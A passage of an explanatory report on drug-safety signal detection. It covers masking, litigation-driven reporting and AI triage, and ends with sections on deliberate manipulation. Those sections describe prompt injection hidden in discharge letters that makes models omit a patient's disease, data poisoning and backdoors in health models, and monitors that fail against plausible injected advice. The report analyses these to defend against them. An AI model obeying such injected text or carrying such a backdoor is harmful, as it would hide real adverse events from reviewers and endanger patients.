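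There are too many flags for each one to plausibly mean that the drug caused the event. Excluding Covid-19 vaccine reports, Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 1,616,441 flags in FAERS (21% of the drug–event pairs there) and 1,203,070 in VigiBase (16%). At ten minutes per flag, one person would need about 150 working years to review those in FAERS. Many of the flags must concern known side effects or symptoms of the patient's illness.

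So organisations have good reason to want software that shortens the list, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence of safety. Only 10% of pairs in Japan's database produce a flag, which Panajotovikj and Mestres attribute partly to the database's size. It has fewer than 900,000 reports spread over almost a million pairs, so many pairs never reach five reports.

### Four errors that fall on the same event

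Three of the four mishandled reports in the invented case are missing from the drug's total, because two are in the queue and one was lost to a false merge. The fourth has the wrong code but still counts towards the total. The table adds the errors one at a time.

| Errors so far | Liver failure / all reports on the drug | PRR | Lower bound | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / 400 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
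| One wrong code | 7 / 400 | 3.5 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Plus one false merge | 6 / 399 | 3.0 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Plus one report in the queue | 5 / 398 | 2.5 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Plus a second report in the queue | 4 / 397 | 2.0 | 0.76 | No |

The flag disappears only when all four errors occur. A team that investigates its own step will correctly conclude that its mistake alone would not have hidden the signal. The coding team, for example, lost one report in 400, which looks excellent on a quality chart.

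The result doesn't depend on the five-report minimum, because other formulas would be missing the same reports. A common alternative requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from those expected if the event were equally common with all drugs. The four remaining reports meet the first two conditions, but chi-square falls from 18 to 2. The lower bound of the IC drops to about −0.9, and that of the ROR to 0.76.

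Losses reduce the ratio much less if they are spread evenly. If the pipeline lost half of all reports at random, the new drug would have four cases in 200 and the other drugs 2,500 in 500,000. The PRR would still be 4.0, with a lower bound of 1.5, although four cases would fall short of a five-report minimum. The PRR falls by half in the invented example because the losses are concentrated on one event with one drug.

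As in triage, a good average can hide such a concentration. Suppose coding, triage and duplicate detection each have a 5% chance of losing any given report, independently of one another. The chance of losing at least four of the eight liver-failure reports is then about 2%. If each step still loses 5% of reports overall but 20% of reports of this kind, that chance rises to about 61%.

Errors can also create a flag. Suppose an analyst pools two databases that hold the same reports and forgets to remove the copies. Every count doubles, so the new drug has eight liver-failure reports in 794 instead of four in 397. The PRR stays at 2.0, but its lower bound rises from 0.76 to 1.01, and the rule flags the pair. Here the mistake draws attention to a real problem, but more often it would waste a reviewer's time.

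This arithmetic doesn't show how often such errors change a result in practice. Nobody has measured that for merging, but researchers have for masking, which affects results through the background counts.

### When a late report counts as a missing one

Two of the four missing reports are only late. Once staff work through the queue, the drug has six cases in 399 reports, the lower bound rises to 1.4, and the rule flags liver failure even though the wrong code and the false merge remain.

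But screening happens at intervals. If reports leave the queue the day after a run, the flag appears two weeks late at an organisation that screens every two weeks, and three months late at one that screens every three months. If 20,000 patients start the drug each month and one in 10,000 of them develops liver failure, six more people are injured during a three-month delay. Because the FDA lists potential signals quarterly, a late flag can also postpone the public notice.

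New cases can still trigger the flag, even if the pipeline keeps losing half of all liver-failure reports on this drug. When the drug's total number of reports has roughly doubled, the database will contain eight liver-failure cases in 794 reports, with a lower bound of 1.01, and the flag will appear. By then doctors will have reported 16 cases. For a common enough harm, a steady loss of reports delays detection but does not prevent it. For a very rare harm, or a drug that few people take, the additional cases needed might take years to arrive.

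### Dilution and masking

A signal can also vanish even when all eight reports are correct and on time. The PRR is a ratio of two shares, so extra reports elsewhere in the table can lower it.

Suppose a television programme about the drug prompts 1,200 people to report nausea or headaches. The eight cases of liver failure and the evidence in their records have not changed, but they now make up 0.5% of the drug's 1,600 reports, exactly the background rate. The PRR is 1.0 and the lower bound is 0.50. About 400 extra reports would have been enough to remove the flag. The extra reports that cause this dilution may be entirely truthful, though someone could also file them on purpose.

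Masking happens when reports about other drugs raise the background rate. Suppose another product draws 15,000 reports of liver failure, perhaps because lawyers are collecting claims against its maker. The background is now 20,000 cases in 1,015,000 reports, or about 2%. The new drug's share is also 2%, so its PRR falls from 4.0 to 1.0 and the lower bound falls to 0.51. About 5,100 of those extra reports would have been enough to remove the flag.

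Researchers express the effect as a masking ratio, which is the PRR without the masking reports divided by the PRR with them. In this example it is 3.9.

Extra reports about other events have the opposite effect. If the database received a million reports on a vaccine and none mentioned liver failure, the background rate would halve and the new drug's PRR would rise to 8. A large influx of reports can therefore hide some signals while producing false alarms about other events.

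### How much masking happens in practice

The Covid-19 vaccination campaign was a large natural test. Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, examined 919 adverse events, each with at least 10,000 reports, in VigiBase, FAERS and Japan's database. They removed duplicates and counted how many drugs each event was flagged with, using the rule with thresholds of 2 for the PRR, 4 for chi-square and three cases. They then repeated the count without reports that listed only Covid-19 vaccines.

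Vaccine-only reports made up less than 5% of the combined total but almost half of the reports VigiBase received in 2021. Including these reports cut the number of flags by an average of 32.4% for the 25 events whose reporting had risen most. VigiBase lost 40% of its flags, while FAERS lost none because the United States sends vaccine reports to a separate database, VAERS.

Some of the affected events were serious. The number of drugs flagged for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was 190 with the vaccine reports included and 280 without them. For headache, the numbers were 221 and 387.

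The average masking ratio was a poor predictor of how many flags disappeared. Headache had an average ratio of only 1.3 but lost 43% of its flags, while Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, had an average of 3.8 and lost 8%. One likely explanation is that many headache flags were only just above the threshold, where a small shift removes them. The masking ratio of 3.9 in the invented example is slightly above the highest average in the study, so the example is severe but plausible.

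Across all 919 events, the median number of flags rose slightly, with or without the vaccine reports. Masking was therefore heavy for a limited group of events but barely visible in the totals. Montes-Grajales and colleagues counted flags but did not establish how many of the hidden ones pointed to real side effects.

In *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) looked for the product with the strongest masking effect on each event. Removing these products from the analysis of EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, revealed 974 additional flags, including some true signals. The strongest maskers were usually products already known to cause the event. Maignen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that significant masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects events with few reports.

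That conclusion is less reassuring for rarely reported events. In the invented case, doubling the background rate of liver failure takes about 5,000 reports for another product. For an event with 50 reports in the database, it takes only 50 more. Montes-Grajales and colleagues studied only events with at least 10,000 reports, so their results don't cover the group in which Maignen and colleagues found most of the masking.

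Masking also changes over time. *Signaling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events* (2022), which used VAERS data, examined how large numbers of reports about other vaccines can hide a signal for a new one, limiting or delaying knowledge of its risks. According to Vidlin, in *How should we be unmasking data in the COVID-19 vaccine era*, the FDA saw that masking delayed early signals at the very start of the rollout. Within a year, the Covid-19 vaccines had enough reports to mask signals for other products, so a check for masking that an organisation ran in January may be out of date by December.

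### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to leave out the vaccine-only reports responsible. When Montes-Grajales and colleagues did this, the number of flags for the 25 events recovered to 7.1% above its pre-pandemic level. The two sets of flagged pairs overlapped by 74.6%. Some change is natural after two more years of reports, but the incomplete overlap means that a normal-looking total doesn't prove that every lost signal came back.

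This works when everybody knows which product is responsible. *Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance* (2013) describes a method the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed to find less obvious cases. An algorithm identifies drug–event pairs with so many reports that they distort the background, then runs a second analysis without them in parallel with the first, so that analysts can compare the two lists. Because the method covers masking by drugs as well as by reactions, it might also help with dilution if the 1,200 extra reports on the new drug all described nausea, but if they were spread over dozens of minor complaints, there might be no outlier to remove.

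Another option is to compare only serious reports. This would remove most of the nausea and headaches, so the eight liver failures would stand out again. It would also remove any liver failure that someone had wrongly marked as non-serious.

Stratification divides reports into groups, such as age bands, and makes comparisons within each group. Dodd, Pacurariu and colleagues, in *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection*, studied children's reports in EudraVigilance, where vaccine reports can dominate the background. They recommend stratifying by age and removing vaccine reports.

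Splitting the reports by age leaves fewer cases in each group. If ages were missing as often as they are in FAERS, only about five of the eight liver-failure reports would include one. Those five would probably fall into two or three age bands, so a team that screened each band separately would find none that reached a five-report minimum. A calculation that adjusts for age and then combines the groups avoids that problem, but the team must still decide how to handle reports with no age.

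A team can also change the comparison group. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* calculates the PRR within a therapeutic area, so that a heart drug is compared with other heart drugs. Symptoms of the disease then appear on both sides of the comparison and largely cancel out, but so does any reaction the drugs share. According to the paper, earlier studies that altered the comparison group, mostly studies of children's vaccines, had found more false negatives.

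*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* shows how much the choice of comparator matters. The researchers first compared drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with one another. Methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of those reports, enough to mask signals for the other drugs. When the researchers used methylphenidate alone as the comparator, the other drugs' signals became 4.8 times as strong or as numerous (the paper's phrase, "amplified signals", could mean either). They also compared methylphenidate with all children's reports in FAERS and still found no strong signal for it, which suggests that masking had not hidden one. They acknowledge that they couldn't rule out masking of rare events.

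Running several comparisons and looking at where they disagree is probably the best of these approaches, but it produces more flags for someone to read. None of these approaches helps with the four missing liver-failure reports, because they all work only on reports that were entered in the table under the right event.

### Machine learning and what it is tested against

Machine learning can use more information than the four counts. Caster, Juhlin and Watson describe vigiRank, a model that ranks drug–event pairs by combining disproportionality with four other features: the numbers of informative reports, recent reports and reports with a free-text description, and how widely the reports are spread across countries. These features predicted emerging safety problems, and the combined model was significantly more accurate than disproportionality alone.

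This should help with the new drug, because four recent, detailed reports from several countries may deserve attention even with a lower bound of 0.76. But the model depends on features that upstream software can damage. Intake software that discards narratives makes reports look less informative, and false merges that remove most of one country's cases make the geographic spread look narrower.

Developers also need a reference set, a list of pairs for which the right answer is supposedly known. *A stratification method based on clustering for the minimization of data masking* used one built from product labels. Its data were 1,081,898 records from China's national database for 2010 and 2011, covering 1,763 drugs and 37,193 drug–event pairs, 12,493 of which appeared on labels. A few drugs were very common, such as levofloxacin, a widely used antibiotic that appeared 111,335 times. The method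 uses clustering, which groups similar items automatically, to form strata in which these drugs distort the background less.

The researchers assumed that if a pair was on a label and the ordinary IC did not flag it, masking was the cause. But a known side effect can go unflagged for other reasons, perhaps because doctors no longer bother to report it or because most other drugs cause it too. A method that recovers more label pairs may simply be flagging more pairs of every kind.

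Labels have another drawback as a test of early detection. Once a reaction is on the label, doctors know about it and may report it more often, so a model can score well on known reactions without detecting new ones any sooner. A fairer test would use only reports from before the reaction was recognised, which requires a reference set with dates. The European time-indexed dataset built with DeepSeek-V3 is a step towards this, provided DeepSeek-V3's extraction errors don't end up in the reference answers.

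Language models have so far played a small part in this step. *Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, a 2026 review by Schreier, Yazdani and colleagues, found 49 relevant studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Only six involved disproportionality analysis for signal detection, while 23 dealt with recognising names of drugs and events in text. The review lists limited external validation (too few tests on data from elsewhere) as one obstacle to wider use.

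Language models can also affect the count an analyst sees. CIOMS describes a proof of concept in which a model turned plain-language questions into queries for a safety database. The model failed on 78.3% of the questions at first, and succeeded on 78.3% after the developers gave it a document explaining the database and its terms. When they narrowed the description of the database without adding the document, it still failed on 50%. An analyst will notice a query that crashes, but may miss one that runs and leaves out a spelling of the drug's name, because the count it returns looks normal even though it is too low.

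### Automated dismissal

AI can also be used after statistical screening has flagged a possible signal. Reviewers then spend much of their time looking for other explanations, especially other drugs the patient was taking. CIOMS describes a 2023 study by Al-Azzawi and colleagues that tried to automate part of this work, using FAERS reports on the migraine drug galcanezumab.

The framework compared it with erenumab, which has the same biological target, and with topiramate and amitriptyline, which treat the same condition in other ways. After calculating which events stood out, it looked for other drugs that appeared unusually often in the reports behind a flag. It did this with a conditional inference tree, which splits data into groups wherever a statistical test finds a significant difference. The researchers then checked those drugs' US labels. If a label listed the event, they removed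 the reports that mentioned the drug and repeated the calculation. A flag that no longer stood out was dismissed. The remaining flags went to reviewers, who had fewer cases to read.

| Comparison drug | Flags dismissed | Reduction in cases for manual review of the remaining flags |
|---|---|---|
| Erenumab | 20.00% | 15.32% |
| Topiramate | 14.29% | 25.39% |
| Amitriptyline | 13.33% | 26.41% |

CIOMS gives no totals, but the percentages in the first column could come from one flag in five, one in seven and two in 15, or from larger totals. If the numbers were that small, one different decision would change the percentages considerably. The saving in reading time is a more reliable result, though the researchers only estimated it.

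CIOMS does not report how many dismissed flags were real side effects, which is the figure that matters most for patients. Medical experts checked the output, and the study concluded that the framework needs further validation. CIOMS presents the framework as a proof of concept and does not describe it in routine use. The software did not fully automate the label check.

The reasoning behind a dismissal can also be wrong. A second drug known to cause an event may explain a case, but it doesn't rule out the first drug. Both may contribute, or the first drug may raise the level of the second in the blood. When a drug is compared with another of the same class, a reaction that both cause may not stand out. CIOMS acknowledges that choosing controls is partly subjective and that the number of alerts changes with the number of controls.

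In the invented case, the Portuguese woman with liver failure had also taken an antibiotic. Suppose all eight reports are in the database with the right codes, but three of the other patients had taken the same antibiotic, and its label lists liver failure. The framework removes those four reports. If the background stays the same, the new drug is left with four cases in 396 reports, a PRR of 2.0 and a lower bound of 0.76, which is almost the same result as the four processing errors produced. The software then dismisses the flag, and a reviewer who works only from the remaining list never sees the four patients who took no antibiotic.

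## Deliberate manipulation of reports and models

The errors in the invented case have all been accidental so far, but somebody who wanted to hide the eight liver failures, or to make a safe drug look dangerous, could try to cause the same errors on purpose. Lawsuits and publicity already distort real reporting databases, often without any deceit. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on AI in other areas of medicine, but the argument that such attacks threaten pharmacovigilance is still based on threat modelling (working out what an attacker could do).

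### Who could interfere, and where

Regulators accept reports from anyone, because a patient with a real injury may have no proof of it. Other people handle the reports later. The motives below are possibilities, not findings about how any of these groups behave.

| Who | What they could gain | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and campaigners | Attention to a harm they believe in | Their own reports |
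| Law firms | Support for a claim that a drug causes an injury | Their clients' reports, sometimes thousands of them |
| Competitors and investors | A fall in a rival's sales or share price | Reports they file under false names |
| The drug's manufacturer | Continued sales and fewer warnings on the label | Every report it receives, before the regulator sees it |
| Software suppliers, or someone who breaks into one | Money or sabotage | The model that every customer uses |
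| Staff and contractors | Money, revenge or a lighter workload | Records, merges, thresholds and training data |

Outsiders can add reports but can't change or remove anyone else's, so they can create a false signal much more easily than they can hide a real one. If none of the new drug's 400 reports described liver failure, adding five invented reports of it would give a PRR of 2.5 with a lower bound of 1.03, just enough for a flag. It would take about 400 extra reports of other events to dilute the eight real cases enough to remove their flag.

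However, the false signal is also easier to expose. Somebody will probably read the five reports behind a flag and can call the hospitals they mention. But 400 reports of nausea raise no flag, so nobody has much reason to check them.

The manufacturer can do more, because it often writes the narrative, chooses the codes and judges seriousness before the regulator receives the case. A dishonest employee could mark a liver failure as non-serious without using AI, but if a model made the first assessment, the employee could later blame the model. Someone at a company or regulator who controls the triage threshold could affect thousands of reports with one change, which a colleague might mistake for routine tuning.

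### Lawsuits and publicity

Excluding Covid-19 vaccine reports, lawyers send 2.5% of the reports in FAERS, a larger share than in VigiBase or Japan's database, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres. For some drugs, the share is far higher. *Post-marketing safety of pentosan polysulfate sodium*, a 2026 analysis of a bladder drug, found that lawyers had submitted 49.2% of the drug's reports and consumers 30.1%.

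The best-known example is isotretinoin, an acne drug that some studies had linked to inflammatory bowel disease. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (Derrick Stobaugh and colleagues, 2013) examined 3,338,835 FAERS cases from 2003 to 2011. Lawyers had filed almost 90% of the reports that linked the drug to the disease, compared with 3.6% of reports overall, according to the trade magazine MedEsthetics. A more recent study of patient records, *Isotretinoin Does Not Increase the Risk of Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (Gupta, Ray and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the association was misleading.

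Lawyers' reports can also exaggerate an association that appears in other people's reports. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined FAERS reports of osteonecrosis, in which bone tissue dies. Of the 7,027 such cases for the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil, lawyers filed 5,937 and health professionals filed 148. The drug's reporting odds ratio was 157.9 in all reports and 6.33 in those from health professionals. The lower figure would still count as a signal, so dismissing the whole signal because of the lawsuits might be a mistake.

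The same reports also masked other drugs' signals. Lawyers filed 25.8% of all osteonecrosis cases in the study. When the researchers excluded reports coded as coming from lawyers, the median reporting odds ratio across the 47 flagged drugs rose by 31%. The lawyers' reports would have this effect even if all of them were true.

Filtering by reporter type is a poor remedy. According to the osteonecrosis study, most reports that lawyers solicit reach FAERS as consumer reports, so the lawyer code misses them. Using only health professionals' reports removes them, but it also removes everything that patients and relatives sent, including the email from the patient's daughter in the invented case. This filter left 35 of the 47 signals, compared with 46 when the researchers excluded only reports with the lawyer code. Some of the lost signals may have come from litigation, but the filter can't show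 which.

Health professionals' reports also have gaps. *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* (2026) examined hair loss after cancer treatment. Most reports about the drug docetaxel came from consumers and lawyers during litigation over permanent hair loss, and the signal was much weaker in health professionals' reports. The researchers concluded that reporter bias had inflated the overall signal. They also suggest that doctors focus on life-threatening effects and may give less priority to hair loss, so the weaker signal could be an underestimate.

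Publicity has similar effects, which researchers call notoriety bias. *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* cites a study by Van Hunsel and colleagues in which media coverage of statins' side effects significantly increased patient reports, many of them emotional and hard to validate. Regulators' warnings can also cause a surge in reports, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*.

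Reports sent by lawyers or prompted by television programmes are not in themselves manipulation. A lawyer's client may have a real injury that no doctor reported, and a programme may prompt a patient to report one for the first time. But a campaign of invented reports could produce much the same counts, and the reporter field doesn't show whether a report is true, so an analyst has to read the reports and contact some of the people who sent them.

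Software that filters out repeated wording could remove reports about real patients and keep invented ones. When a law firm uses one template for hundreds of clients, their reports look alike, and the software may wrongly merge them as duplicates. Someone inventing patients could use a language model to word each report differently.

### Prompt injection

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review, defines prompt injection as putting text into a model's input that the model treats as an instruction instead of as data. The user can type the instruction, which is direct injection, or it can be inside a document that the model reads, which is indirect injection. The indirect form matters more here because safety reports are documents from strangers. A successful injection could make a model omit an adverse event, give a report a low triage score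 or overstate its urgency.

An outsider who doesn't want a case noticed has little reason to hide a report in this way, because they can just not report it. But a manufacturer has to send serious cases to the regulator, so a dishonest employee might prefer a report that meets the legal deadline but that the regulator's software ranks low. Other people have more reason to push their own reports up the queue.

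An instruction in one report usually affects only that report. It could have a wider effect if a model reads many reports together, for instance to summarise a case series, or if several companies' models read the same journal article.

Researchers have tested prompt injection mostly on models that give medical advice. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku). Each of its 12 scenarios had an unsafe recommendation that the injection was meant to produce, such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. The study ran each scenario three times per model with the injection and three times without it.

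The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection and in 4 of 108 without one. In 75 of the 108 conversations with an injection, the manipulated advice persisted two turns later. Claude-3-haiku was the most resistant of the three models and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. The researchers then tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three larger models. The attack worked every time on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times out of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

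Developers have since released newer models, and five attempts per model are too few to give a precise rate. The attack simulated malicious software that altered the patient's messages on their way to the model, which a person reporting a side effect could not do. In the study, safety training did not reliably stop injected text from changing medical advice, but the 94% success rate is weak evidence of how often injected text would mislead a model that extracts facts from a letter.

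The risk depends heavily on where the text appears. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, tested 13 older open models (which anyone can download and run) by placing instructions either in the user's question or in a document supplied with it. Without a defence, the share of answers that could cause severe harm was 64–99% for instructions in the question and 2–64% for those in a document. These rates are probably somewhat high, because the researchers counted an answer as unsafe when the judging model gave an unusable verdict. Even so, the range for documents shows that the choice of model matters a great deal.

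In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task closer to the work of a safety department, summarising hospital letters. They hid instructions in discharge letters and medical images. One attack was meant to make the model leave out the patient's disease. In one example, the normal summary named a kidney cancer, while the manipulated one gave only general reassurance.

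The researchers then tested whether the summary alone would reveal the attack. A second model, which saw the summary but not the letter, flagged 2 of 50 summaries under one version of the attack and 1 of 50 under another. Two physicians who judged a sample of the answers flagged almost none of those with omissions. Comparing the summary with the letter would be a much better test, but summaries would save no time if people did that for every report.

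### Defences against injected text

Having several models check one another offers limited protection against injected text. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested two systems in which several AI agents discuss a medical case before answering. In one of them, MDAgents, running on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without injected text and almost two-thirds of cases with it. All the agents had read the same injected text, so they tended to make the same mistake. Several models that read the same safety report would have the same weakness.

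Sakib and colleagues also tested seven existing defences and one of their own, using 591 exam questions about patients and eight kinds of injected text. The table gives results for most of these defences, with MDAgents running on two models. Each figure is the share of previously correct answers that changed to the one the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
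| Markers around the patient's record | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| A warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| PromptGuard 2, which flags suspicious records | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| PromptArmor, which finds and removes injected text | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injection | – | 54.7% |
| The researchers' own defence | 3.7% | 7.4% |

The existing defences worked best against text that gave the model an order. They often missed text that read like a clinical opinion, such as a note claiming that a team of specialists had agreed on a treatment. Even with the best existing defence against it, that note succeeded in 31% of cases on Qwen and 44% on Llama.

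Screening for instructions could also flag genuine safety reports, because a follow-up letter may legitimately ask the recipient to disregard an earlier version or change the outcome. PromptGuard 2 flags the whole record, and in the test a flagged record got no answer. A safety department that rejected flagged reports in the same way would suppress some genuine cases, so a person would need to read the flagged reports.

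The researchers' own defence looks for unsupported judgements instead of instructions. One model labels each sentence as a finding, such as a test result, or a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation. If a judgement supports the system's answer, another model checks all the judgements against the findings alone. The defence removes any that fail, and the system answers again. In safety reports, this could catch a planted sentence that calls an event trivial when the findings include a hospital stay.

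Sakib and colleagues' defence would not catch a false finding. They write that an altered laboratory value is outside its scope and that someone has to check the value at its source. That is a large gap in pharmacovigilance, where most of a report consists of claimed findings. The defence is also weaker against an attacker who can see each answer and rewrite the text up to five times, and such attacks succeeded in 27–35% of cases. A stranger who writes to a regulator normally can't see the triage score, though a public dashboard might show how software coded the event.

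The defence removes true judgements that the model can't confirm, which is a more serious problem for early signals. On the hardest set of questions, accuracy was 37% without a note and 83% with a true and helpful one, but the defence reduced the 83% to 52%. In the invented case, a doctor's opinion that the new drug caused the liver failure is true, but nothing published supports it yet, so a defence of this kind might delete it from the report.

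Hauke and colleagues instead examined the model's internal activity. A second model translated that activity into ordinary language, and a third judged whether the translation showed signs of an imposed instruction. This method caught 49 of 50 omissions under one version of the attack on letters and 45 of 50 under the other, compared with 2 and 1 from the summaries alone.

The monitor did much worse when the attack added something plausible. One hidden instruction made the model recommend a particular blood-pressure drug in all 50 cases, and the monitor flagged only 7. On a second model, it flagged 6 of 50 cases both with that attack and with no attack. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies that rent a commercial model over the internet usually don't have.

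False alarms would also burden staff. In the omission test on letters, the monitor flagged one of 50 clean letters. The FDA's duplicate detection system processes about 8,000 new reports a day. If the same rate held for those reports, staff would have to examine about 160 false alarms daily. Nearly every alarm would be false, because real attacks would presumably be very rare.

Simpler defences can make some models more vulnerable. In the benchmark by Lee, Jang and Choi, telling the model to prioritise its system instructions over any document reduced severe harm from injected documents for one model (from 7.8% to 1.6%) but increased it for another (from 64.1% to 71.9%). A company therefore has to test a defence with the model it uses, and test it again when it changes the model.

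### Data poisoning

Data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from. It can give the model a general bias, such as treating one drug's reports as unimportant, or a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a particular feature appears. A poisoned model keeps making the same mistake until someone replaces it, whereas prompt injection has to succeed again with each report.

In pharmacovigilance, training data often come from routine work. Triage models learn from assessors' past decisions, and the translation assistant that CIOMS describes learns from translators' corrections. An employee who makes those decisions or corrections can therefore influence the model without access to its code.

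Abtahi (2026) reviews 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. Attackers in these studies typically needed 100–500 poisoned examples and usually had success rates of 60% or more. Abtahi argues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, so a larger dataset does not automatically weaken the attack.

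If that holds for safety reports, one employee could add enough poisoned examples to compromise a model. A set of 250 would be about 1.7% of the data that Bergman and colleagues used for their Swedish triage model, and about 0.2% of the reports on which Hakim and colleagues trained their translation models. But the 41 studies did not test these systems, and the number an attacker needs could depend on the type of model and the attack's aim.

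Outsiders might also influence a model if it learns from the reports they send. Lareb's triage model, for example, gives each drug a value based on how often assessors marked its past reports for clinical review. Suppose a similar model has learned from 18,000 reports that needed review and 32,000 that didn't, and a drug has 20 reports in each group. Its value is about 0.6. People then send 300 minor complaints about the drug, and assessors correctly mark them as not needing review. When the developers retrain the model, the drug's value drops to about −2.2. The next report of liver failure on that drug will probably get a lower score.

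Ordinary testing may not reveal a poisoned model. Developers usually hold back some of the data for testing, and if an insider has mislabelled liver-injury reports throughout, the held-back reports contain the same wrong labels. The model then appears accurate because it reproduces those labels. Testing can also miss a backdoor if the test data never contain the feature that triggers it.

Hauke and colleagues cite *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* as evidence that language models, both open and commercial, are also vulnerable to poisoned training data in tasks on prevention, diagnosis and treatment. This evidence comes from laboratory tests on patient-care tasks and doesn't show that anyone has attacked a working system.

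Abtahi's paper also describes eight hypothetical attack scenarios. It rates its confidence in five as medium and in three as low. In one low-confidence scenario, a group spends $50,000 to $200,000 on fake patient visits so that an AI note-taking system fills medical records with false histories that other models later learn from. The paper's estimate that detecting an attack would commonly take 6 to 12 months is a projection, because there were no incidents to time. In Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi says the work does not suggest such attacks are happening.

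As a defence, the paper proposes running several different models, including older versions of the same one, and having people examine the cases on which they disagree. An older version could help in the Lareb-style example because it would still give the drug its earlier value. But models that learned from the same mislabelled reports may all give the same wrong answer. The paper describes its proposed set-ups as unvalidated and does not assess their cost.

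### Threat modelling for pharmacovigilance

*The Silent Risk* (Poojary, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, deals directly with AI in pharmacovigilance. It uses structured threat modelling and war-gaming to work out how nine classes of attack might affect report intake, signal detection and submissions to regulators. It assesses whether each scenario is plausible and does not present any as a confirmed incident.

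Besides prompt injection and data poisoning, four of the classes could change what a model says about a report:

- altering text or images so that a model misreads them
- compromising a supplier
- manipulating the limited amount of text that a model can consider at once
- jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to break its own rules

Two others mainly steal information. Model extraction copies a model by studying its answers, and model inversion and membership inference try to recover the data it was trained on. These could expose patients' details but wouldn't directly hide a signal. The ninth, denial of service, overloads a system, so it would mainly cause delays.

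Compromising a supplier has the widest potential reach, because one altered update could affect every customer. Abtahi's paper describes a hypothetical poisoned medical model that affects 50–200 institutions and gives this scenario medium confidence, partly by analogy with the attack on the software company SolarWinds. Customers would struggle to detect the fault by comparing results, because they would all have it.

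Poojary also argues that two features of pharmacovigilance could make attacks worse. The first is the compulsory exchange of reports. If someone alters a report before a company submits it, the altered version can pass to other companies and regulators, which have no obvious reason to doubt it. This is plausible because ordinary duplicates already spread this way.

The second is validation. Companies have to show that the software they use for regulated work performs as intended, and they often do this for one fixed version. If researchers discover a weakness, a company may need to repeat much of the validation before it can install a corrected version. Meanwhile, it has to keep using the faulty model or go back to processing reports by hand.

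But a fixed model can't learn from newly poisoned reports, and an unexpected change in its output is easier to investigate. The greater danger is probably that a company can't quickly switch the model off while it prepares a replacement.

The preprint adds that AI agents, which can take actions as well as give answers, could turn a mistaken assessment into a change in the database or a submission to a regulator. It proposes three levels of defence: procedural controls, adversarial testing during validation, and anomaly detection shared between organisations. These defences have no measured results in pharmacovigilance.

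### What an attacker would have to overcome

An attacker who wants to hide a case may have to tamper with several reports of it. The hospital doctor, the patient's daughter and the manufacturer could each report the same liver failure, and altering one report leaves the other two intact. Duplicate detection can weaken this protection. If the software links the three reports and chooses the altered one as the reference case, only that version enters the statistics, though a reviewer can still open the others.

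Copies in other databases also provide some protection, but a copy shows the original details only if it was made before someone changed the report. Comparing the databases automatically would also turn up many innocent differences, because coders often choose different terms for the same illness, so a deliberate change of code would be hard to pick out.

The original letter is usually the best evidence that someone has altered a record. A reader who compared the two would see that the record left out a liver failure, even without finding the hidden instruction that caused the omission. But checking the letter won't show that a report was false from the start. Detecting that requires contacting the doctor or hospital, which is difficult when the reporter is anonymous or the contact details are invented.

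Expert reviewers can recognise an implausible case only if they see it, so an attack on triage can succeed without fooling them if it keeps the report in the low-priority pile. Experts can also miss an omission when they judge a fluent summary without the source, as physicians did in the study by Hauke and colleagues.

An outsider would find it very hard to hide all eight liver failures, because they would have to interfere with letters from eight hospitals before anyone read them. The manufacturer could hide the cases it receives, but not those that doctors send straight to the regulator. A compromised model supplier could affect both sets of reports if the manufacturer and the regulator used the same model.

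## Separating detection, policy, disposition and audit

In the invented case, the software that scored the two women's reports as a match could also merge them, so one wrong judgement put a false merge in the database. Anyone who manipulated that software could also cause false merges. If an organisation divides the work into four functions, one error or successful attack is less likely to determine what happens to a report.

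### The four functions

Detection produces a finding about a report or a group of reports, such as the probability that two of them describe the same patient. Policy is the written, versioned rule that states which action a finding requires or permits. Disposition is the action itself, such as queueing, merging, closing or submitting the report. Audit independently records and checks findings, rules and actions, including those that raised no alarm.

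| Function | Input | Output | Possible owner | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
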